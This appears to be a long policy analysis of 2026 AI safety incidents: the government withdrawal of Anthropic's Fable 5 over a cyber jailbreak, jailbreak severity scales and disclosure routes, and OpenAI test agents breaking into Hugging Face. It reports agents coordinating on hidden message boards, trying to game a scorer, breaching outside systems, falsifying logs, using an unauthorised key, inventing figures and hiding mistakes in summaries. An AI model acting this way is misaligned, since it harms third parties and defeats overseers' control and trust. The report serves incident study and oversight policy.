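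The legal dispute is about whether using a model over the internet counts as exporting it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a user receives an answer but never sees the model's weights or code. The Commerce Department had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software was not an export, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The government could reply that rivals can copy a model's abilities by training their own model on its answers. Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that the government could also argue that an answer useful for building a cyberweapon is itself controlled technology.

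Rozenshtein considers the government's authority plausible but finds the facts unclear and says the letter sets no standards. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June to overturn the order, a week before the controls ended.

### How the new classifier works, and what it costs

Anthropic's repair was a new classifier. A classifier is a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks those that look dangerous. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four groups:

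- **Prohibited uses**, such as writing ransomware, which the classifiers should always block.
- **High-risk dual uses**, such as breaking into a network to test its defences. Professionals do this legitimately, but the classifiers block it because Anthropic can't yet tell who is asking.
- **Low-risk dual uses**, such as finding flaws that other available models can also find. The classifiers block many of these requests.
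- **Benign uses**, such as ordinary debugging, which the classifiers should allow.

Blocking many low-risk requests gives Anthropic a safety margin, because a jailbreak that gets slightly past the classifiers may reach only material that Anthropic would have been willing to allow. More serious jailbreaks unlock a specific harmful behaviour, and the worst, universal jailbreaks, unlock a whole class of them. Anthropic put Amazon's finding in the mildest group.

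During the suspension, Anthropic trained the new classifier to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report. If the classifier blocks a request, the user gets a notice and the request goes to Opus 4.8, a less capable model. Anthropic says the classifier stops the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and that the few answers that get through aren't detailed enough to help an attacker.

At that rate, an attacker would need more than 100 attempts on average to get one answer. The figure covers only the reported technique, and a different wording might work more often. Resilient Cyber says CAISI independently verified the 99% figure, but Anthropic attributes only the general praise of its safeguards to CAISI.

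The new classifier also refuses more harmless requests during routine programming. Anthropic didn't say how many in its announcement, but even a small error rate can affect many people. Suppose programmers send a million requests and 100 of them use the jailbreak. A classifier that catches 99 of those and wrongly blocks an extra 1% of the rest would refuse about 10,000 harmless requests, or roughly 100 for each attack it stopped.

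Moussouris had predicted that any fix would make the model worse for defenders, and the extra refusals partly support this. When Resilient Cyber's writer asked the restored Fable 5 for recent research on jailbreaks, the classifier sent the question to Opus 4.8.

The classifier leaves the model's abilities intact, but Anthropic can loosen it later if it is too strict, and it restricts users far less than withdrawing the model did.

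### Was the order proportionate?

Withdrawing Fable 5 stopped people from misusing it, but the benefit depends on what else an attacker could use. If Anthropic's tests are right, GPT-5.5 or Kimi K2.7 would have given the same help, so the order did almost nothing about the behaviour Amazon had reported. The order did much more if someone could have extended the jailbreak to abilities that only Fable 5 had. Officials may have believed this was possible, but they published no evidence for it.

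The government had milder options. It could have asked Anthropic to send every cybersecurity request to Opus 4.8 until the new classifier was ready, which would have left Fable 5 available for other work. It could also have exempted vetted American organisations from the start, as it did for Mythos 5 two weeks later. The restriction on Mythos 5 was particularly hard to justify for those organisations. Anthropic had given them a version with fewer safeguards, so a jailbreak of Fable 5 was not new evidence about the risk they posed.

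Restricting access by nationality also didn't fit the danger well. Taken literally, the order let an American criminal keep using Fable 5 but barred foreign engineers at Anthropic from working with it, even to repair it. It removed the danger only because Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign and so cut off everyone. But if Amodei refused any interim limit, as Sacks says, officials had a much better reason to impose a strict one for the first few days.

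The suspension placed a substantial burden on users. Anthropic says it had deployed the model to hundreds of millions of people. Security teams lost a tool for finding flaws, and companies that had built the model into their products faced interruptions. But a successful attack on a power grid or a bank could do so much damage that making one even slightly less likely might justify 18 days of inconvenience.

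On the public evidence, pausing Fable 5's cybersecurity functions for a few days would have been proportionate. Withdrawing both models from everyone was disproportionate, and it became harder to defend each day the government published no evidence.

Unpublished evidence could change this judgement. CAISI might have found that the jailbreak enabled attacks that no weaker model could carry out. One of the other companies that called officials might have reported something worse than Amazon did, or intelligence agencies might have known that a foreign service was already using the models. Any of these would justify a quick and broad restriction. But the government lifted the controls after Anthropic introduced a classifier aimed at one technique, which suggests officials had not found a much wider weakness.

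### What CNAS would have done

CNAS published its analysis while Fable 5 was still offline. It criticized the government for having no standard way to assess how serious the jailbreak was, but took no position on the severity itself. It recommended that CAISI and the National Security Agency run a permanent process for reported jailbreaks. Officials would reproduce each attack, try variants of it, test it on other companies' models, rate its severity, inform the rest of the government and decide when it was safe to tell the public.

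CNAS would rate a jailbreak on four points:

- **Universality:** whether it works for one prompt, many prompts in one field, or many fields.
- **Depth:** whether it works in a single exchange, a long conversation or an extended agent task.
- **Unlocks:** how dangerous the resulting material is, and whether people could already get it elsewhere.
- **Diffusion:** how many people can obtain or reproduce it.

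The response would become stricter as the rating rose, starting with a patch, then moving to broader repairs and identity checks, and finally to withdrawal. The government could also help likely victims strengthen their defences. If this process had existed in June, officials would have had to compare Fable 5 with other models before deciding on a restriction. The process would have taken longer than a day, so it would also need a rule for temporary limits during testing.

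### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Anthropic proposed its own scale for jailbreak severity with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. On 30 June it listed four criteria. After Fable 5's return it published a fuller draft, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which added levels and a scoring method. The scale is meant to give people a shared way to describe how severe a jailbreak is, as CVSS does for software flaws.

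| Criterion | What lowers the score | What raises it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Attackers can already do the same with existing tools | The model produces expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts |
| Breadth | The jailbreak works on only one software flaw | It works for many targets and kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | An attack takes skilled prompting and many attempts | It works on the first or second try |
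| Discoverability | Finding the jailbreak takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter is keeping it secret | It is already public |

An assessor adds the four scores and converts the total into a level: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). Each level is supposed to be several times more serious than the one below. If the capability gain is zero, the assessor stops there and rates the jailbreak CJS-0, however easy or well known it is.

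Assessors can raise the calculated level but not lower it. They can raise it, for example, if no repair is possible soon or if the model has revealed a critical flaw in widely used software.

Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that makes a model find Log4Shell today is CJS-0, because every security scanner already detects the flaw and the capability gain is zero. A jailbreak with the same result in December 2021, when no other tool could find the flaw, would have received a higher level because it would have given attackers something new.

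Anthropic's argument about Amazon's finding works in the same way. If weaker models could do everything in the report, the capability gain would be at or near zero and the jailbreak would probably be rated CJS-0 on the scale. The criterion is sensible, but Anthropic helped write the rule that makes its own argument in the dispute decisive.

Because the score depends on a comparison with existing tools, the same dangerous behaviour will score lower as developers release more models capable of it, even though attackers as a whole will have become more capable. An assessor could rate every jailbreak as minor while the total danger grew.

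For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are using to cripple a power grid, Anthropic promised to begin temporary repairs as soon as it had confirmed the severity. It also said a team would monitor the main reporting channels day and night. Its announcement didn't specify what it would do at the lower levels, so users and governments can tell roughly how dangerous a jailbreak rated CJS-2 is, but they have no deadline for its repair.

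Resilient Cyber objects that people will doubt a scale owned by the companies it is used to assess, and recommends moving it to an independent body such as OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security standards. The rule against lowering a calculated level protects only partly against this problem, because the developer may still choose the four scores. Resilient Cyber also points out that a jailbreak is more dangerous in an agent with access to a company's servers than in a customer-service chatbot, and the four criteria don't directly measure this difference.

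0DIN, which pays researchers for AI flaws, has a rival scale called *Jailbreak Evaluation*. It gives a higher score to a jailbreak that works on many companies' models, while Anthropic's CJS has no criterion for that. Anthropic has called CJS an early draft and asked for criticism, so its criteria may change.

### Where researchers can report a jailbreak

A severity scale is useful only if someone receives the report. The table shows the reporting routes available in August 2026, according to *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (2026) by Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who have both reported jailbreaks.

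| Developer | How to report | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 | An open programme on HackerOne, a site for reporting security flaws | Unpaid; researchers must agree with Anthropic on when to publish |
| Anthropic, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | A reward programme for accepted researchers | A secrecy agreement, which applies even after a repair |
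| OpenAI, for the same weapons | A reward programme for accepted researchers | A secrecy agreement covering prompts, answers, findings and communications |
| Google | Feedback buttons and a legal complaint form | No place to explain the method and no promise of action |
| SpaceXAI, formerly xAI | An email address | No guarantee of a reply |
| Meta | No dedicated route | Excludes jailbreaks from its programme for security flaws |

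In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

Google argues that a disclosure programme is the wrong approach because these problems need long-term work. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that developers can sometimes block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Anthropic's new classifier, which it trained in under three weeks, is some evidence for their view.

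Secrecy is reasonable until the developer has fixed the jailbreak. But a secrecy agreement with no end date also stops researchers from telling the public about the jailbreak afterwards, and may stop them from warning another company whose model has the same weakness. Anthropic's cyber programme avoids the second problem by letting researchers report the same jailbreak to other developers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute this openness to pressure from the June suspension, since Anthropic kept its programme covering weapons closed.

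In 2025, Longpre and co-authors had argued in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* for a shared system with a standard form for reporting AI flaws, legal protection for researchers who follow agreed rules, and a way to send each report to every company it affects. Longpre and colleagues released a reporting tool, FLARE-AI, in July 2026. It puts part of this into practice by passing reports to CERT/CC, which coordinates the disclosure of software flaws.

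Barton-Cooper and Gleave want one independent clearinghouse to rate each jailbreak, notify all affected developers and the relevant governments at the same time, and set a limited period of secrecy while developers make repairs. It would also publish statistics on how long each company took. It would have to guard its collection of working jailbreaks very carefully, and developers would have to accept its ratings.

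Amazon could contact Anthropic directly because it was an investor and business partner. But Anthropic and the government had no independent body they both trusted to rate how serious the finding was, and the dispute reached the White House before anyone had settled that question.

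## AI agents' unauthorised actions and how they were disclosed and reviewed, July to October 2026

Ten days after Claude Fable 5 returned to service, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. The agents were trying to get a passing score on a cybersecurity test. Nobody had jailbroken a model or asked for an attack. The break-in was a control incident under the US agencies' October definition.

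### Models without outside users

Most of the agent cases of 2026 arose in training or testing. About 95% of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on a research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a research organisation that tests advanced AI models. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model whose cybersecurity filters OpenAI had switched off for the test.

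Rules written for deployed models may not cover such cases. Closing customers' accounts does not stop agents that the developer started itself. Of the restrictions O'Brien and colleagues list, the useful ones here would have been cutting off the agents' access to other software and shutting down the model.

More testing before release isn't an obvious remedy either, because the danger arose during a test. OpenAI explains in its technical report on the attack that it disables safeguards in these tests to measure the most a model can do. The barriers around the test environment then have to contain the model without those safeguards.

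### The warnings from May to July

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents earlier. Its technical report, published on 26 August, gives these dates:

- **Around 26 May:** An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and cases of forbidden internet access.
- **27 June:** A monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to a cybersecurity test, but on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop.
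- **5 July:** After the agents' activity had overloaded an internal service, responders found that someone had taken administrator control of it. They took the service offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials.
- **6 July:** OpenAI reported a flaw in the service's software to JFrog, the company that makes it.
- **7 July:** Cybersecurity tests resumed. By the next day, agents had reached the internet again.

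OpenAI handled the software flaw much better than the agents' behaviour. Engineers have known for decades what to do with a flaw in someone else's product, and JFrog heard about this one within a day. But the leaders in charge of incident response didn't realise at the time that the agents had a message board, or why it mattered that they were communicating. OpenAI closed the routes the agents had used and restarted the tests, although the agents could still look for others. Some of the agents had been in training while the earlier message board existed.

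Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signs OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI concedes that some of them could, with hindsight, have triggered an earlier response.

The decision on 27 June is the hardest to defend. Stopping an internal test for a few days delays a measurement, which is a much smaller burden than interrupting the work of a huge number of users, as the withdrawal of Fable 5 did. The third question of proportionality, whether the harm prevented justifies the burden, is therefore much easier to answer for a test. Developers can set a low threshold for stopping one, such as any sign that agents have got past the barriers meant to isolate them. The on-call staff had to use their own judgement, and the alert may have looked like another odd result from a test that was supposed to involve hacking.

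### One day or eight weeks

Hugging Face discovered the intrusion without OpenAI's help. It cut off the agents on 13 July and published a disclosure on 16 July, saying it had reported the attack to law enforcement. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face described the attacker as "an autonomous AI agent" and didn't know who was responsible.

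On 17 July OpenAI, as a Hugging Face customer, asked the company whether the attack had affected its data. At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, OpenAI received an alert about unusual activity inside its research systems. Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere and contacted the company again. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response, which made it likely that both companies were investigating the same attack. OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July.

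The delay can look short or very long, depending on where one starts counting.

| Clock starts | Clock stops | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| 19 July: the alert that led OpenAI to the attack | 20 July: OpenAI tells Hugging Face | 1 day |
| 16 July: Hugging Face discloses the attack | 21 July: OpenAI discloses its involvement | 5 days |
| 11 July: agents enter Hugging Face's production systems | 20 July: OpenAI tells Hugging Face | 9 days |
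| 27 June: the alert after which the test continued | 19 July: OpenAI begins stopping the tests | 22 days |
| About 26 May: staff see forbidden internet access | 21 July: OpenAI discloses its involvement | 56 days |

OpenAI responded quickly by the first measure. The last two measures are more relevant to prevention. OpenAI couldn't have warned Hugging Face in June about an attack that hadn't happened, but it could have stopped the tests.

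Sources also give different dates for the start of the attack. OpenAI begins its account on 8 July, when agents reached the public internet. According to Dubach's summary, Hugging Face's timeline begins at 02:28 UTC on 9 July, with the first action the company could recover, and the agents entered production on 11 July. The dates are compatible because each company starts with the first relevant event in its own records.

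The 19 July alert was also partly luck. It came from separate actions against OpenAI's own systems, and at first nobody connected it with Hugging Face. If the agents had left those systems alone, OpenAI might have learned of its role later, perhaps from Hugging Face, which had found the name of an OpenAI server during its investigation.

Governments can wait much longer to be notified than Hugging Face did. TechRadar reported that 84 days passed before OpenAI notified Australia of a breach by its agents, compared with the nine days in the table.

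### Who made each case public

In September, outside researchers revealed that OpenAI's agents had filled a dormant German wiki with about 17,000 posts. The wiki had received about 20 edits in the previous ten years, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). OpenAI acknowledged the episode the day after the researchers published their report.

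OpenAI officials already knew about the wiki activity. According to CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain*, the company said it hadn't disclosed the activity because it wasn't a security incident and resembled behaviour that OpenAI had reported before. CNA adds that OpenAI acknowledged some other cases only after third parties had reported them, including an intrusion into RubyGems, a repository of software packages.

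Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The earliest of those tests took place in April, three to four months before the disclosure.

The table adds four cases that OpenAI published on 16 September. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* gives the dates when OpenAI discovered them.

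| Case | When it happened | When the developer knew | When the public knew | Who disclosed it first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents broke into Hugging Face (OpenAI) | July 2026 | 20 July | 16 July; OpenAI's role on 21 July | Hugging Face |
| Agents filled a German wiki with posts (OpenAI) | Spring 2026 | Weeks before disclosure | 4 September | Outside researchers |
| Models breached three organisations (Anthropic) | From April 2026 | By 30 July | 30 July | Anthropic |
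| A model put a file online in order to cite it (OpenAI) | October 2025 | 25 May | 16 September | OpenAI |
| A model used an exposed access key without permission, then invented figures (OpenAI) | By 25 May 2026 | 25 May | 16 September | OpenAI |
| Models hid mistakes in summaries of their work (OpenAI) | By 9 July 2026 | 9 July | 16 September | OpenAI |
| A model inserted unrelated instructions into such summaries (OpenAI) | By 9 August 2026 | 9 August | 16 September | OpenAI |

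The last four cases took 114, 114, 69 and 38 days from discovery to publication, and the file case took longer. OpenAI said all its September reports covered behaviour it had observed in the previous six months, while CNA dates the earliest case to October 2025. Both can be right, because OpenAI seems to count from when it noticed the behaviour. The model had uploaded the file at least 206 days before OpenAI noticed.

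Outsiders found the wiki posts because they were on a public website, and Hugging Face had its own logs. A misleading summary inside a training run leaves no evidence that outsiders can see, so the public is likely to learn of it only if the developer looks for it and chooses to publish.

The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that the wiki case doesn't clearly fit the EU code's reporting deadlines, which are for security breaches and serious harm. Nobody was hurt, and editing a website that is open to anyone is hard to call a breach. The incident was still a useful early warning that agents were coordinating in places where nobody had told them to write.

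### Three reviewers and six days at OpenAI

On 29 July OpenAI agreed to let outsiders investigate how the agents had behaved in the Hugging Face attack. Two METR employees and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, carried out the investigation and published a joint report. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, to analyse the evidence.

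The reviewers planned to spend two days at OpenAI. They saw about 285 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning. OpenAI had selected these by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the reviewers raised questions about how OpenAI had assembled the evidence, it invited them back twice. On the third visit it gave them a much larger set, which it had selected with a simple search for agents that had used the message board. The total came to about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. The reviewers also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

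METR says the extra visits significantly changed its report. This is a good reason not to fix the length of a review at the start. If the review had ended after two days, the reviewers would have had to rely on a sample the company had chosen, which probably overrepresented agents that took part in the attack.

They found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack, so what Hugging Face had called an "agent" was hundreds of agents. Many agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed. The test's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of its targets have this problem. Agents kept looking for ways to cheat, shared what they learned and divided up the work. Some joined the attack even though they recognised it was outside their assigned task.

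The agents' main aim seems to have been to find out how the automatic scorer worked. They had worked out the expected answers within hours, but believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained those answers. As far as METR knows, OpenAI hadn't built that check, so the agents could have cheated successfully without attacking anyone.

The agents also looked for ways to change the records of their own actions. In roughly 7% of the transcripts, the reviewers found entries that agents had falsified. All were small tests and easy to spot. The reviewers found no sign that an agent had erased a record afterwards, but they couldn't rule it out, because agents gained further control of OpenAI's systems before OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July. Aviation's rules on preserving evidence assume that wreckage stays as it is unless a person moves it, but an AI agent may still be running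 and able to edit the logs. A developer therefore needs to keep a copy of the logs that its agents can't reach.

### What the reviewers could not check

The Decoder lists the access that METR thinks independent investigators need for a thorough job. The reviewers got some of it.

| Access METR recommends | What it had in this case |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the research model behind most of the attack |
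| Complete transcripts, or the environments in which the agents worked | About 1,300 transcripts, most of them missing small parts |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Automated searches of the training data | Outside the agreed scope |

OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the research model after the attack, and told METR that its own researchers couldn't use it either. This was sensible containment, but it prevented investigators from running the same system again, which is their biggest advantage over crash investigators. A procedure could keep the model contained and still allow reruns by letting reviewers use a preserved copy on isolated computers under supervision. The isolation would need to be much stricter than in the agents' last test, because they got out of it.

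The scope also left out some of the most important questions. OpenAI limited the review to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the first message boards in May and the attack on OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. The reviewers were not to judge whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, how training had produced it, whether the agents might have done worse, or how well OpenAI had responded. Nobody in the joint review could therefore assess the decision to let the test continue on 27 June.

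Reading the material by hand would have taken too long, so the reviewers gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. Those agents made mistakes that the reviewers didn't notice for some time, and often accepted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. METR saw no sign that the agents doing the analysis had lied, but isn't confident that it would have noticed. Checking their work with another developer's model would have been useful, although OpenAI might have objected to sharing its transcripts with a competitor's system.

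OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. It limited direct quotations of the agents' reasoning to 30, compared with more than 100 in the private version. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing else important to METR's conclusions, except where the report notes it. METR also admits that the wish not to discourage companies from inviting reviewers affected some drafting and redaction decisions, but it stands by its conclusions.

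The review was independent in the sense that OpenAI neither employed nor directed the reviewers. But unlike the NTSB, they depended on the company for access to evidence, time and permission to publish, and the company commented on their draft. METR had good reason to praise OpenAI's openness, since the company kept agreeing to requests it could have refused, but another company may refuse similar requests.

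### OpenAI's account beside METR's

OpenAI published its technical report on the same day as METR's. METR had not seen it beforehand or agreed to check its claims. OpenAI says the security company CrowdStrike helped validate key findings, but OpenAI's lawyers had hired CrowdStrike, so this was expert advice and not an independent review.

Each report covers matters the other leaves out. OpenAI describes the earlier warnings and its response, and reports that agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and downloaded four private collections of Hugging Face's code. METR describes how the agents organised themselves and why they joined in.

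OpenAI and METR also differ in emphasis on the agents' motives. OpenAI says the agents went to Hugging Face because they inferred that it might hold solutions to their tasks. METR found that stealing answers was less important to the agents than understanding the scorer. The agents' aims may have changed between 8 July, when they were asking each other for public material from Hugging Face, and the attack. Their motive affects which fix would work, because hiding the answers better would do little to stop agents that already have them and want to know how they will be graded.

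OpenAI calls the attack an outlier that required a rare combination of impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages that drew other agents away from their work. It reports that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure during the test can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software. METR did not test this claim.

Even if the figure is right, it may be less reassuring than it sounds, because OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. For example, if 5% of 20,000 agents would attack a system under test conditions, a hundredfold reduction would cut the number of attackers from 1,000 to 10. In this case, a single agent set up the main message board, and hundreds of others then found it.

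### OpenAI's framework for reporting misalignment

After the wiki case, OpenAI promised a standard for deciding what to publish, and it released *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* on 16 September. Misalignment here means behaviour that conflicts with a model's intended goals, instructions or safety limits. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* quotes OpenAI as admitting that its earlier disclosures had been "ad hoc", because it had often waited to publish several cases together.

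Gulf News' *OpenAI unveils system to track and disclose AI misalignment incidents* describes the process. Any employee can flag a case. Safety and alignment staff then establish what happened, what they still don't know, whether it affected anyone outside the company and whether to publish. They put the case on one of three tracks:

| Track | Type of case | Target for publication |
|---|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | Needs little further investigation | 6 business days |
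| Minor investigation | Needs more technical review | 12 business days |
| Larger investigation | Complex; may require notifying third parties or a wider safety review | None |

Six business days are at least eight calendar days, and twelve are at least 16. Either target would be a large improvement on the 38 to 114 days in the earlier table. OpenAI will also publish before it has fully corrected the behaviour. That is reasonable for most cases of misalignment, since an outsider can't simply copy the behaviour as they could copy a jailbreak.

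The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026) reports that the Hugging Face attack would have gone on the third track, so the framework sets no deadline for the kind of case in which other people most need a warning. A full investigation can't always finish in 12 days, but a short first notice could come early, as it does under the EU's cybersecurity rules. OpenAI did this in July, when it announced its involvement within two days of the alert, and it published the details five weeks later.

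The first six reports include the four cases in the table above. In one of the other two, models used a software repository as a message board. In the other, a group of agents shared files through a public website although their task allowed only local files. The file sharing happened in April 2026, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*.

OpenAI warns that the reports don't show how often misalignment occurs or cover every known case. For example, it found 27 summaries with inserted instructions, but readers can't calculate a rate without knowing how many summaries it checked. They would need that rate for each model to see whether the problem was growing from one model to the next.

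The biggest weakness is that OpenAI decides what to investigate and what to publish. An employee who thinks a case is serious can flag it, but safety and alignment leaders decide, and they disclosed nothing about the wiki before outsiders did. A published list of cases that must be disclosed would reduce this discretion. OpenAI plans to develop more objective criteria with other developers, outside researchers, standards bodies and regulators, and is working on ways to report incidents to the US government.

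In its August technical report, OpenAI promises a separate incident response procedure. OpenAI will define which behaviours require escalation, including attempts to get around barriers and unauthorised coordination between agents, and will link each severity level to a response. It will also specify who can stop a test, isolate a system, notify those affected and approve a restart. If such triggers had existed in June, the message board alone should have been enough to escalate the case to senior staff. The report gives no numbers or deadlines for these triggers.

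The Indian Express reports that Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese company Moonshot AI also disclosed similar incidents months after they happened. OpenAI noted in September that no industry-wide framework set explicit standards for such disclosures. Anthropic disclosed the breaches of the three organisations itself, which OpenAI did not do with the wiki, but outsiders have no deadline to hold a company to when it announces cases one at a time. In August, Google and Meta had no dedicated programme for outsiders to report jailbreaks, a related problem.

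### Pauses and the conditions for ending them

Developers restricted their own models several times during these months, though no public order required them to. OpenAI had already paused staff access to a model built for long tasks after it behaved in ways that earlier tests hadn't caught. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) says that the company restored limited access only after it had written new tests based on those failures, improved the model's training, begun monitoring whole sequences of actions and given users more control. OpenAI published this account on 20 July, the same day it linked its agents to the attack on Hugging Face.

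After the attack, OpenAI blocked the test involved. By 23 July it had shut down all work with the family of research models, except for one little-used version that it found and stopped on 29 July. On 25 July it ended all training and use of the main model and others derived from it. It now decides separately whether to restart each type of work, subject to limits on the network and the model's instructions, monitoring and review. Less risky cybersecurity tests aren't automatically allowed to resume. This is more careful than the restart on 7 July, when OpenAI had repaired the known routes and let the tests continue.

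In August OpenAI paused some reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding successful attempts) for two weeks. It kept its largest planned training run on hold while it used smaller runs to test the safeguards and gather more evidence about the models' behaviour, according to a company statement that the commentator Zvi quotes. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, it said in *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, it announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

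In September, OpenAI paused again, this time halting training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. Reports differ on the reason. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) attributes the pause to an incident on 20 September, when an agent in training got past limits on its internet access. The Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed US government websites during the summer. Both may have contributed, since OpenAI was disclosing the older cases while it dealt with the new one. The company said it would resume once it was confident that additional safeguards were in place.

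Later that month, OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). In internal tests, the model hadn't reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

These pauses are good evidence that a developer will sometimes accept delays for safety, even while competitors continue. They were also easier to impose than withdrawing a popular product would have been, because no customer loses a service when a training run stops.

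The conditions for ending them are much weaker. Nobody outside the company can check whether it is "confident". Each grounded 737 MAX 9, by contrast, had to pass an approved inspection before it flew again. A comparable condition for a training run might require outside testers to spend a set number of hours trying to get agents past the new barriers, and the monitors to catch at least an agreed share of the attempts. OpenAI would have to choose those numbers before it saw the results.

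## Governments begin to write the procedure, September to December 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic had decided for themselves when to restart their tests and when to tell the public about their agents' break-ins. In the autumn of 2026, governments began to take part in those decisions. US agencies published advice, the White House demanded reports, and the European Commission tried out an existing law.

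### The ten practices

On 16 October NIST, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. ExecutiveGov reports that an executive order had directed agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (SI), so the document's full term is "SI control incident". The term doesn't mean the agent is cleverer than people.

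A control incident can occur without a victim. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) gives an example that Anthropic disclosed in October. The company had asked a model to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website, and between May and August it submitted 20 incomplete visa applications. The department processed none of them and said nobody had compromised its systems, but the model had still gone beyond its task. Other examples in the document include moving machinery, contacting outsiders and making payments without permission.

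The agencies define a control near miss as an event that fell short of an incident but created a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one". If a filter had blocked the outgoing visa applications, the episode would probably have counted as a near miss.

Four of the ten practices deal with preparation and detection. The agencies tell operators to expect agents to find and exploit mistakes in their set-up, to keep logs where agents can't change them, and to plant "canaries", decoys that raise an alarm if an agent reaches somewhere it shouldn't. The other six are closer to an incident procedure, and National Law Review describes them in detail.

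The operator should automatically shut down the agents involved in an incident, revoke any credentials they reached and pause similar agents. It should also remove anything that would let the shut-down agents back in, such as planted code or a hidden message channel. OpenAI's on-call staff did much less on 27 June, when they let the test continue after an alert.

The operator should preserve the model's weights, its environment and time-stamped logs, as far as an investigation needs them. The logs should include actions that a control rejected, so that investigators can see what else the agent attempted. The agencies advise having people verify the key facts and using models from a different family to cross-check them. This advice addresses a real weakness, because METR had to analyse the Hugging Face attack with one of the models that had taken part in it.

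**Recovery.** Before restarting, the operator should rebuild from verified copies, repair or report any flaws the agent exploited, and check that the stronger controls would have caught the incident. Replaying the agent's recorded actions against those controls is a useful minimum, but it tests only a known route. OpenAI had closed the known routes before it resumed its tests on 7 July, and agents had reached the internet again by the next day. The agencies also recommend having both people and AI systems attack the controls, according to The Vanguard USA. That test would be more likely to reveal another route.

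An incident during training needs extra care because training strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. If an agent passed a task by breaking out and training continued, the model could learn to break out more often. If the developer penalised every transcript in which the model mentioned breaking out, the model might learn not to mention it. The agencies therefore ask for recovery methods that neither reinforce the behaviour nor make it harder to detect.

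The operator should notify everyone whose systems the agent compromised, including those it only passed through on the way to a target, and give their security teams timelines and transcripts. The operator should also meet its legal reporting duties, then voluntarily tell NIST and the NSA about control incidents and near misses. These voluntary reports should explain what the agent did without permission, why it did so, and which systems it damaged.

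No rule currently requires companies to follow these practices. According to National Law Review, they will probably become a benchmark for judging whether a company behaved reasonably, and appear in contracts and insurance questionnaires. That is plausible, and it would give the practices some force without a new law.

### Attackers' instructions and affected third parties

The agencies exclude from control incidents any actions that an attacker caused through a prompt injection or a deliberately corrupted model. They start from the legal definition of a cybersecurity incident, in which somebody attacks a system or its information. In a control incident, the AI system itself causes the problem. An attack that makes an agent obey a hidden command is already a cybersecurity incident, and the agencies have other guidance for those.

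The line is harder to draw when agents influence each other. Many of OpenAI's agents joined the attack on Hugging Face after reading messages from other agents. The more natural reading is that those messages were not an "adversarial source", because OpenAI was running all the agents and no attacker was directing them. If the messages did count, most of the attack would fall outside the definition. But an agent could also pick up instructions that a stranger's agent had left on a public website, and investigators might not be able to tell who wrote them.

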